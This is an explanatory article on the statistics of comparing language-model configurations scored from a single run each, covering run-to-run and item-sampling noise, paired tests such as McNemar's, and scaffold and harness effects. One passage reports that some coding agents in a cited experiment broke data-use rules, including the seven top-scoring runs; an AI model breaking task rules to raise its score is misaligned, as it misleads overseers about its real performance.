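# Comparing many model and method configurations from a single run each

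## A grid of configurations, each scored once

Researchers measure what a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) can do by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, and counting how many it gets right. The score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, how much the model reasons before it answers, and the software that connects it to tools, so many studies test combinations. A *configuration* is one model combined with one method and its settings, and a *run* is one complete pass of one configuration over all the items. A study that crosses several models with several methods produces a *grid* of configurations, with one score in each cell.

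In a single-run grid, researchers run each configuration on the test items once, then rank the configurations by score and name the top one the winner. Repeating the runs would change the scores a little, because models usually answer with some randomness, and using a different set of items would also change them. Estimating how much of the ranking would stay the same requires statistics.

### Why researchers run each cell once

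Configurations are usually run only once mostly because of money. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks (shared test sets), using several scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). This took 21,730 attempts at tasks and cost about $40,000. After some additions, the total was roughly $46,000 for 242 runs, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), or about $190 a run, and most of the leaderboard's benchmarks still had a single attempt per task. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed a later version of the same data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and again found that repeated observations of the same cell were rare. The research group Epoch AI often runs each model 8 to 16 times, but Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in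 *Do Repetitions Matter?* that smaller teams may not be able to afford that.

A team with a fixed budget can also learn things from running many configurations once that it can't learn from rerunning a few. Kapoor's team found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs, which they could not have learned by testing a single configuration many times. Sometimes a developer also has to choose from the whole grid. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of a developer who must choose among 40 configurations, from 8 models and 5 prompts, using only 30 test items.

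The remaining reason for running each configuration only once is the belief that a second run would give the same score. This is the reason that needs checking, and a medical study from August 2025 explicitly relied on it.

### The ophthalmology grid

*Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) examines which version of OpenAI's GPT-5 answers eye-medicine questions best, and at what cost. It compares three model sizes (GPT-5, mini and nano) at four reasoning-effort settings each, for a total of 12 configurations. The dataset has 260 multiple-choice questions from a paywalled professional course, 20 from each of 13 subspecialties.

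The team first screened all 12 configurations on 26 of the 260 questions, dropped the three that used minimal effort, and scored the other nine and three older models on the full set. Each cell below gives the percentage correct in the screen, then on the full set.

| Model | Minimal effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 / not run | 100.0 / 95.0 | 96.2 / 95.4 | 92.3 / 96.5 |
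| GPT-5-mini | 88.5 / not run | 92.3 / 92.7 | 96.2 / 94.2 | 92.3 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 69.2 / not run | 92.3 / 77.3 | 88.5 / 82.3 | 88.5 / 83.1 |

GPT-5 with high effort came first on the full set, at 96.5%. Of the older models, o3 scored 95.8%, o1 92.7% and GPT-4o 86.5%.

Every score came from a single pass. The team justified this by citing its earlier work with GPT-3.5, which had shown "substantial to almost perfect repeatability". That is thin evidence for GPT-5, because GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model (it got 55.8% on these questions) and repeatability varies a lot between models. When Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues ran eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems, Grok-4 changed its answer on about 10% of the problems and the GPT-4 family on about 35%. The newer models in that test were generally steadier, so the team may well have been right about GPT-5, but the ophthalmology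 study lacks the repeated runs needed to check.

Perfect repeatability would also have solved only part of the problem, as the screen shows. On its 26 questions, GPT-5 with low effort got everything right, two more than with high effort, but on 260 questions it got four fewer. GPT-5-nano with low effort tied with the eventual winner in the screen but finished last of the nine, 19 points behind. The screen also eliminated GPT-5-mini with minimal effort, although two nano configurations with the same score survived. Such changes in order are unsurprising with only 26 items, but they also happen, on a smaller scale, with 260 or 500.

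### What a reader might conclude from such a table

GPT-5-high got 251 of 260 questions right, so it is true that this cell scored 96.5%. The figure becomes uncertain when a reader uses it to predict what the configuration will score next time.

A claim that A beats B needs an error bar on the difference between their scores. GPT-5-high finished ten questions ahead of o1 and two ahead of o3. The ten-question lead is considerably stronger evidence than the two-question one, but a ranked list shows only that GPT-5-high placed above both.

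Calling one cell the best means claiming that its configuration beats all the others at once. The claim is also weak because the researchers chose that cell for its high score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

The claim that a method helps is about a whole column of the grid. Across the three GPT-5 sizes, high effort got 712 of 780 answers right and low effort got 689. This comparison uses more data than any single cell, but readers usually take it to apply to models outside the grid too, and three related models from one company are limited evidence for that.

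A table can therefore be good evidence for how pairs of model and scaffold rank, but poor evidence for how the models rank on their own. Hardy and colleagues measured this with a reliability coefficient, which is the variance in scores from lasting differences divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from noise. A value of 1 means the ranking contains no noise. The coefficient lay between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models regardless of scaffold. The coefficient rises when a field contains both very strong and very weak systems, so it can be close to 1 while the top three places remain undecided.

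### These items, or items like them

Each of these claims could answer either of two questions, and many papers don't state which. The *fixed-benchmark question* is which configuration is better on exactly these items. The *new-items question* is which is better on items of the same kind that were not in the dataset. An ophthalmologist choosing a model is asking the new-items question, because the questions the model gets in the clinic won't be those 260 exam questions. A developer checking whether an update broke anything on a standard test may only need to answer the fixed-benchmark question.

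*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, calls the two "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". They need different error bars because they involve different sources of noise. On a fixed benchmark, the only noise is *run-to-run noise*, the variation in score when the same configuration is run again on the same items. For new items there is also *item-sampling noise*, which arises because the dataset happened to contain these items and not others. (Some papers, such as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), call these prediction noise and data noise, respectively.) Together they make up the *total noise*. In data on 22 models, NIST found wider intervals for generalized accuracy, as expected, and noted that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

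A configuration's *true score* therefore has two meanings. For the fixed-benchmark question, it is the average over infinitely many runs on these items. For the new-items question, it is the average over infinitely many items of the same kind. Below, the term has the second meaning unless otherwise noted.

### Standard errors, p-values and power in small numbers

Suppose configuration A gets 70 of 100 items right. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and for a proportion p on n items it is

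$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 points. A 95% *confidence interval* reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 61% to 79%. Over many studies, intervals built this way contain the true score about 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the formula by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, which makes it an answer to the new-items question. It covers both kinds of noise even though there was only one run.

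Configuration B gets 64 of the same 100 items right. Because A and B answered the same items, we can compare their results item by item, which is called a *paired comparison*. Suppose both are right on 60 items, both are wrong on 26, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 4. Only the 14 disagreements help show which is better. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. That 18% is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

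By convention, researchers call a difference real when the p-value is below 5%. If the two configurations are in fact equal, that result is a *false positive*, and the convention limits false positives to at most one in twenty tests of equal pairs. It does not limit how often tests miss a real difference. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. Suppose A would win 10 of every 14 disagreements in the long run. With only 14 disagreements, A must win at least 12 for the p-value to fall below 5%, which would happen in about 19% of studies. The test's power is therefore about 19%, while researchers planning an experiment commonly aim for 80%. A non-significant result from such a weak test is not evidence that A and B are equal.

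The example also shows how the two questions differ. If A and B each gave the same answers on every run, A would certainly be better on these 100 items, and the p-value of 18% would apply only to other items.

Antaki and colleagues used this kind of test, corrected for multiple comparisons, and gave a confidence interval for every score. The interval for GPT-5-high was 94.2% to 98.5%. Its lead over o1 was significant (P = .04), but its lead over o3 was not (P = .87). In the paper's summary box, they nevertheless describe GPT-5-high as "outperforming all others", though they make an exception for o3 in the full abstract.

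### How often evaluation papers test their differences

That study did well by the standards of the field. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which authors print the top result in bold and often don't test it. Three literature surveys support this, but their results shouldn't be averaged because they cover different papers.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. de Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, used GPT-4o to label more than 2,000 papers and found statistical tests in about a quarter of those that claimed a state-of-the-art result. Papers without such a claim used tests more often, although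 they needed them less.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, reported that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% to 28.0% between 2022 and 2024. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues cite these numbers as describing language-model evaluation papers in general, which is a broader field. De Wynter also saw a drop from 2023 to 2024 among papers claiming the state of the art, so the direction is probably right.

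### The running example: 48 configurations, 500 items

An invented grid makes it possible to know the truth and see what a single run does to it. Let 8 models and 6 methods give 48 configurations, each run once on the same 500 items, for 24,000 graded answers. Each configuration has some probability of getting each item right, and four numbers describe those probabilities:

- The mean success probability is 0.64 for every configuration, so each has a true score of 64%.
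- The variance of the success probability across items is 0.18. This is large for a mean of 0.64 (the maximum is 0.23) and means that a configuration nearly always gets most items right or nearly always gets them wrong.
- The average within-item variance is 0.05. For an item with success probability x this variance is x(1 − x), which is zero for a certain answer and 0.25 for a coin flip.
- Item difficulties correlate at 0.9 between configurations: what is hard for one is usually hard for the others.

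With a within-item variance of 0.05, two runs of the same configuration would disagree, one right and one wrong, on about 50 of the 500 items. Over three runs, the result would change on about 15% of the items, which seems realistic compared with the 10% to 35% in the mathematics test above.

Miller shows that the variance of a score is the sum of the two variances divided by the number of items. For one run of one configuration this gives

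$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.18 + 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1 points. The simple formula for a proportion, with p = 0.64, gives the same answer. A 95% interval is then about 4.2 points to either side, so a configuration whose true score is 64% can easily score 61% or 67%. For the fixed-benchmark question only the 0.05 counts, and the standard error falls to 1.0 point. A researcher who sees one run can calculate the 2.1 but not the 1.0, because a single right or wrong answer per item doesn't reveal how much of the variation would recur on a second run.

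The correlation of 0.9 makes comparisons between configurations more precise, because an unusually easy set of items raises all 48 scores together, and much of that shared error cancels in the difference between two scores. The correlation has no effect on the error of a single score.

The invented table gives all 48 configurations the same true score, so every difference in it is noise and any winner wins by chance. This is a deliberate simplification, and it is false for most real grids. For example, noise can't explain the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano. The later calculations relax the assumption where they need configurations that really differ.

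## Why the same configuration scores differently on another run

A run turns a configuration's probability of success on each item into a right or wrong answer. If $p_i$ is the probability for item $i$, the *law of total variance* splits the variance of a single graded answer into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{answer}) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{across items}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_i[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{within items}}$$

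The first part is large when some items are much harder than others, and the second is large when the answers to individual items are unpredictable. The variance of a score is their sum divided by the number of items $n$, as long as chance affects each item independently.

In the running example, item-sampling noise is $\sqrt{0.18/500}$, or 1.9 points. Combining it with the 1.0 point of run-to-run noise gives a total standard error of 2.1 points rather than 2.9, because it is the variances that add. If the question is how a configuration would score on new items, removing run-to-run noise would only reduce the standard error from 2.1 to 1.9 points.

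The average within-item variance of 0.05 could come from slight uncertainty on every item, or from 100 of the 500 items being coin flips while the other 400 always come out the same way. In the second case, the 50 or so items on which two runs disagree would all be among those 100.

### Random choice of tokens

The most familiar source of run-to-run noise is randomness in how models generate text. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called *temperature* gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

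For right-or-wrong answers, the variance within items and the variance across items add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success probability. In the running example, that is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23. Lowering the temperature makes the answer to each item more predictable, but if the average stays the same, the variance across items rises by as much as the variance within items falls. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found this pattern when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run-to-run noise was larger at temperature 0.8, item-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, and the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a benchmark score more repeatable, but a single run still gives no better an estimate of performance on new items.

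### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

Two runs at temperature 0 often differ, although they should match exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers can then diverge further.

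Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, credit this explanation to earlier work by Yuan and colleagues and by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab. They themselves measured how much the scores of coding agents vary on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with unit tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They combined three models with two scaffolds and tested each pair at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the twelve settings gave 60,000 attempts. The table gives the mean score over the ten runs in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

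| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the noise in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but this is weak evidence of a real increase because ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Temperature 0 more clearly lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore won't get rid of noise, and a team that does so may end up measuring a different and worse configuration.

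Devstral-2 with nano-agent closely matches the running example, with 500 items, a score near 64% and run-to-run noise of about one point. Most of the other settings were noisier. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items implies an average within-item variance of about 0.11, more than twice the example's 0.05. Within each setting, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

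### How small differences grow in agents

An agent reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results, so an early difference can grow over many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, whose attempts run to thousands of tokens, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0.

In one case, Qwen3-32B attempted the same issue in Django, a web framework, twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

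A large share of the benchmark's tasks are solved on some attempts but not others. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. The researchers estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so the outcome would vary between attempts on 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, that share was 27%.

The researchers expect longer tasks to bring more variance, which is plausible, but they didn't vary the length of the tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result also can't exceed 0.25, the value for a coin flip, so the standard deviation of the score between runs can't exceed 2.2 points on 500 independent tasks. Benchmarks of long tasks tend to be smaller, though, and with 50 tasks the limit is 7 points.

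A pass-or-fail result also hides how much the quality of the work varies. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents working code that trains a model to predict flight delays and asked them to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen, using the AUC, a continuous measure of how likely the trained model is to rank a late flight above a punctual one. The original code scored 0.715. They ran each of three agents with each of two language models, 52 times per pairing.

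The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, so repeating one pairing changed the score by more than switching from the worst pairing to the best. When the researchers took three runs from each of two pairings with the same model, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. They also tried a larger model from the same family as one of the two models. It raised the average by 0.0091, far too much to be chance over that many runs, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of the comparisons between single runs.

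This noise came from what the agents did, and perhaps also from unrecorded changes at the companies that host the models. Almost none of it came from the scoring, since retraining the delivered code changed the AUC by about 0.0002. The figures leave out ten runs that broke the rules on data use, including the seven highest-scoring runs in the experiment. This is one task, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would average out most of the variation. The result matters most to teams that choose an agent by trying it once or twice on their own task.

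### Judges that change their minds

Many benchmarks have no unit tests or answer key and use a second model as the judge. If the judge's output is also partly random, a configuration can get different scores for identical answers. LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks that require tools, uses two model calls to score each task. The first writes a list of criteria for the task, which can change from run to run, and the second grades the agent's work against that list.

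Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran one agent, based on the model MiniMax-M2.7, through the whole benchmark 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. These were complete reruns, so both the agent and the judge varied. Separating their contributions to the spread would have required grading the same saved attempts repeatedly.

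The standard deviation of 5.4 points across the 23 runs is suspiciously large. If the 95 tasks were independent, it could be at most 4.7 points at a mean of 69.4%, and only if every task had the same chance of success. Some tasks must be easier than others, so the real limit is lower. This suggests that something raised or lowered the chance of success on many tasks together. It isn't proof, because even if the true standard deviation were 4.7 points, 23 runs would show 5.4 or more about 15% of the time.

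### Shocks that hit a whole run

A server may time out for an hour, or a company may replace the model behind a name without notice. A laboratory may switch to a new judge between Monday's runs and Tuesday's. Events like these affect many or all items in a run at once, so they add a term that the number of items doesn't divide:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{V_{\text{across}} + V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{run}}$$

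Suppose that shocks with a standard deviation of 1 point affect the scores in the running example. The total error rises from 2.1 to 2.4 points, which hardly matters. With 50,000 items instead of 500, the error would be 0.2 points without shocks and 1.0 with them. Shocks therefore account for a larger share of the error on larger benchmarks.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety benchmarks and had to discard 2,000 answers recorded under the name Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. The hosting service also mattered. His software failed to find an answer in 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice responses from one service, which cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.6% from two others.

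In a grid, the harm a disturbance does to the comparison depends on which configurations it affects. A stricter judge that graded all 48 configurations would lower every score but might leave the order mostly intact. If it graded only the last model's six configurations, that model would look worse than it is.

With several runs, researchers can look for shocks, which move all items together, by estimating run-to-run noise in two ways. The first is to take the standard deviation of the whole-run scores. The second is to measure how much the answers to each item vary and combine the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that the second method is far more precise when items are independent. In a simulation with 100 items and 5 runs, the variance of its estimate was about 500 times smaller. But the second method misses shocks, so if the first estimate is clearly larger, a shock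 is the likely reason.

### More variation than coin flips allow

*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026) starts from the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the probability of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Given that probability, repeated attempts should behave like flips of a biased coin. In practice the results often vary more than that, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

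The authors handle it by letting the coin's bias vary too. The success probability comes from a beta distribution, and a single parameter κ (kappa) controls how tightly it clusters around the predicted value. In the usual form of this model, the number of successes in m attempts has a variance of

$$m\,p(1-p)\left[1 + \frac{m-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

With ten attempts and κ = 9, the variance is 1.9 times the variance of coin flips. This extension fitted the data much better than the plain model on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Toolathlon (tool use). The ranking of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but the plain model's uncertainty estimates had been much too small.

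Overdispersion can arise without shocks, because an agent may be better at certain tasks than its general ability predicts, and that would persist from run to run. With only one attempt, m is 1, the bracket equals 1 and κ drops out of the formula, so a single run of one configuration looks the same with or without overdispersion.

### Methods that train a model

Some methods in a grid may involve training, such as fine-tuning each model on extra data. Training has its own randomness, and every item is tested on the model from the same training run. Rerunning the finished model therefore doesn't show how much the score would vary if the model were retrained.

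Before large language models became common, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much different sources of randomness change results in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five tasks, from image classification to predicting how protein fragments bind to an immune molecule, and varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds (starting values for the random number generator) for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The network's random initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. The researchers also repeated the automatic search for good training settings 20 times with each search method, and on average this added as much variance as the initial weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement that new papers on these tasks reported.

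The networks were small by today's standards, so the proportions may not carry over to fine-tuning a large model. The same sources of variation are still present, and their effect seems to depend on the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared models that differed only in their training seed. On the benchmark nq, such pairs differed significantly more often than chance predicts, and on hellaswag less often. If one of the six methods in the running example were fine-tuning, each of its eight cells would contain one trained model, and the 2.1-point standard error would not include variation between training runs.

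### Choices that reruns never vary

Reruns also don't vary the prompt, the scaffold, the decoding settings or the *harness* (the software that presents the items and scores the answers). This is not a problem if a team wants to know how a model performs with the team's own prompt and scaffold, since those are part of the configuration. But it is a problem if the team wants to say that one model is better than another, because the prompt and scaffold are then arbitrary choices that could have been different.

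In the table from Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points with nano-agent at the recommended temperatures. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold on which DeepSWE-preview was trained, the two models are half a point apart. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so run-to-run noise can't explain the change. A team that used only one of the scaffolds would not discover this change by rerunning the evaluation.

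In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked systematically for such reversals among three small open models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families, on five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt template, the decoding settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring rule, which gave 48 combinations on four of the benchmarks and 12 on the fifth. For each pair of models, they counted how many combinations put each model ahead and divided the smaller count by the total. The result is 0 if the order never reverses and 0.5 if the combinations split evenly. On TruthfulQA, the highest value for any pair was 0.48, with 23 of the 48 combinations contradicting the other 25 or so. On the benchmark with the fewest reversals, the highest value was 0.25. On XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, all six possible orders of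 the three models appeared.

These numbers overstate the effect of the harness. The measure counts any difference, even a single item out of 295, and Li and colleagues didn't test the differences against noise. Two models of nearly equal ability would often swap places even if the harness had no effect.

Other results in the paper are harder to attribute to noise. When the harness scored TruthfulQA by the probability the model assigned to each answer option, all 12 combinations gave the same order. When it scored the text the model wrote, up to 36% of combinations gave a different order from the majority. The researchers also ran one Qwen model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, and the scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a bias benchmark. Each package used its own sample of 300 items, but that gives each score a standard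 error of less than 3 points. The scores probably differ mainly because the packages measure different things, such as the probability of a whole answer or only of its letter.

In a joint exercise, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics benchmark and got different scores, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 post about Gringras's study. The institutes traced the discrepancy to how their software read the answers and to different token limits.

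Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, once directly and once with each of three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored answers in the October 2026 version. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which splits each question into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. But on a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

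Much of the loss seems to come from the implementation, in which the copies of the model usually didn't see the answer options of multiple-choice questions. When Gringras put the options back in a test on two of the benchmarks, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Without that test, a reader of the grid might conclude that splitting up tasks makes models less safe, and reruns with the same implementation would seem to confirm it.

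The answer format could also change which model scored higher. On 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models answered in their own words. With so few items, neither lead is certain, but a 30-point swing is hard to attribute to noise. The two formats were also scored differently, so question wording may not be the only cause.

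Gringras used a coefficient similar to Hardy and colleagues' to measure how reliably an average over the benchmarks would rank the models, where 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking. He estimated it at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The February post had given the coefficient as 0.000 and concluded that safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. With only six models and four benchmarks, the revised interval is too wide to support that conclusion or its opposite.

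### What the answers from one run contain

One run of one configuration produces 500 answers, each marked right or wrong. The share of right answers gives the total noise from items and decoding. But the answers can't be used to estimate the variance from shocks, training or fixed choices, because they all come from the same day, the same trained model and the same harness.

The list doesn't show how the total splits into its two parts either. Three very different configurations could produce it:

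| Configuration with a true score of 64% | Variance across items | Variance within items | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 320 items, always wrong on 180 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| The running example | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.0 point |
| A 64% chance on every item | 0 | 0.23 | 2.1 points |

All three configurations have the same total noise, but a second run would distinguish them. The first would repeat every answer, and the third would change about 230.

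Even without a second run, the other cells of the grid somewhat narrow the possible range of run-to-run noise. Decoding luck is independent between configurations, so if two configurations tend to succeed on the same items, some items must be easier for both. In the running example, the covariance between the answers of two configurations is 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.16. If both vary equally across items, the variance across items must be at least that large. That leaves at most 0.07 of the total variance of 0.23 within items, which limits run-to-run noise to about 1.2 points, compared with a true value of 1.0. The limit is this tight only because the correlation is so high, and it would narrow the range very little for configurations that succeed on different items.

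## How far to trust the order in a single-run ranking

Ranking configurations means judging, for every pair, that the higher one is better. When two configurations are tested on the same items, the error in the difference between their scores is smaller than you would estimate from their separate error bars.

### The error in a difference

Suppose A and B each answered the same items once. Subtracting B's result from A's on each item gives 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 if they agreed. The average of these numbers is the gap between the two scores. For one item, the variance of the difference is

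$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

where the covariance measures how far the two results rise and fall together from item to item. In the running example each variance is 0.23 and the covariance is 0.9 × 0.18, or 0.162. That leaves 0.136, and dividing by 500 items and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.65 points. If A and B had answered two different sets of 500 items, there would be no covariance to subtract, and the standard error would be 3.0 points.

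The difference has an item part and a run part, just as a single score does:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{(0.18 + 0.18 - 0.324)}_{\text{across items: } 0.036} + \underbrace{(0.05 + 0.05)}_{\text{within items: } 0.10}$$

When two configurations are scored on the same items, most of the effect of item difficulty cancels in the difference between their scores. Run-to-run noise doesn't cancel, because it is independent for each configuration. In the example, pairing removes 90% of the item-sampling variance and none of the run-to-run variance, so run-to-run noise makes up 74% of the variance of a difference, compared with 22% of the variance of one score.

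To be significant in a single test at the 5% level, the gap must reach 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.2 points. Readers often use a cruder check, which is whether the two confidence intervals overlap. Each interval reaches 4.2 points to either side, so readers who rely on this check would dismiss any gap below 8.4 points.

The subtraction only works if both configurations faced the same items. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) found that one of her own designs would give one configuration a modified copy of the code repository and the other the original. The tasks differed despite having the same names, so she treated the pairing as invalid.

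### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers, the usual paired test is the one Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It needs only a table of four counts. Here is a possible result for two configurations from the running example:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 286 | 42 |
| A wrong | 26 | 146 |

A scored 65.6% and B 62.4%, a gap of 3.2 points. They disagreed on 68 items, which is also the expected number for two equally good configurations in this example (500 × 0.136). McNemar's statistic compares the lead of 16 items with what 68 coin flips would produce:

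$$\frac{(42-26)^2}{42+26} = \frac{256}{68} \approx 3.76$$

The result is just below 3.84, the threshold for a p-value of 5%, and gives an approximate p-value of 5.2%. The exact coin-flip calculation, used earlier in the 100-item example, gives about 7%. For the exact p-value to fall below 5%, A would have had to win 43 of the 68 disagreements, a lead of 3.6 points.

The 432 items on which A and B agree don't enter the formula. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show that deleting such items leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged, and they recommend dropping items that are unlikely to separate two versions of a model. What matters is how many disagreements lie behind a lead. The same lead of 16 items can be overwhelming evidence or almost none:

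| Only A right | Only B right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 42 | 26 | 7% |
| 108 | 92 | 29% |

A published table of scores looks the same in all three cases, so a reader can't run the test unless the researchers release their results for each item.

These p-values apply to performance on new items. On the fixed benchmark, the standard error of a difference in the running example falls to 1.41 points, and the 3.2-point lead would have a p-value of about 2%. A is therefore probably better on these 500 items, but the evidence is slightly too weak to say the same for new items. However, the 2% can't be calculated from one run of each configuration alone.

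### How often one run reverses a pair

If the true gap between two configurations is known, the standard error gives the probability that a single run of each puts them in the wrong order. The table below shows this probability for new items and for the fixed benchmark, counting an exact tie as half wrong. The last column gives the power of a single test on new items.

| True gap | Wrong order, new items | Wrong order, fixed benchmark | Test detects the gap |
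|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 27% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 points | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 points | 3% | 2% | 44% |
| 5 points | 0.1% | 0.02% | 86% |

The order is right much more often than a significance test can confirm it. With a true gap of 2 points, the better configuration comes out ahead in 89% of studies, but the lead is significant in only 23%. A lead that isn't significant is therefore still some evidence, and someone choosing between two equally expensive configurations should normally take the higher-scoring one. The test is for deciding whether to publish the stronger claim that it is better.

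### How noisy real comparisons are

The noise in the running example is assumed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, measures the noise in real evaluations. For each benchmark, Wang applied paired comparison to every pair of models with item-level results. This *all-pairs* method covered more than 100,000 pairs. Where models had answered each item several times, Wang also split the noise into its two parts.

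On most benchmarks, the total noise in a difference was about as large as the total noise in a single score:

$$SE(A-B) \approx SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This rule of thumb lets a reader judge a gap from the accuracy and the number of items alone. In the ophthalmology study, it puts GPT-5-high about 2.7 standard errors ahead of o1 but only about 0.6 ahead of o3, which agrees with the study's own tests.

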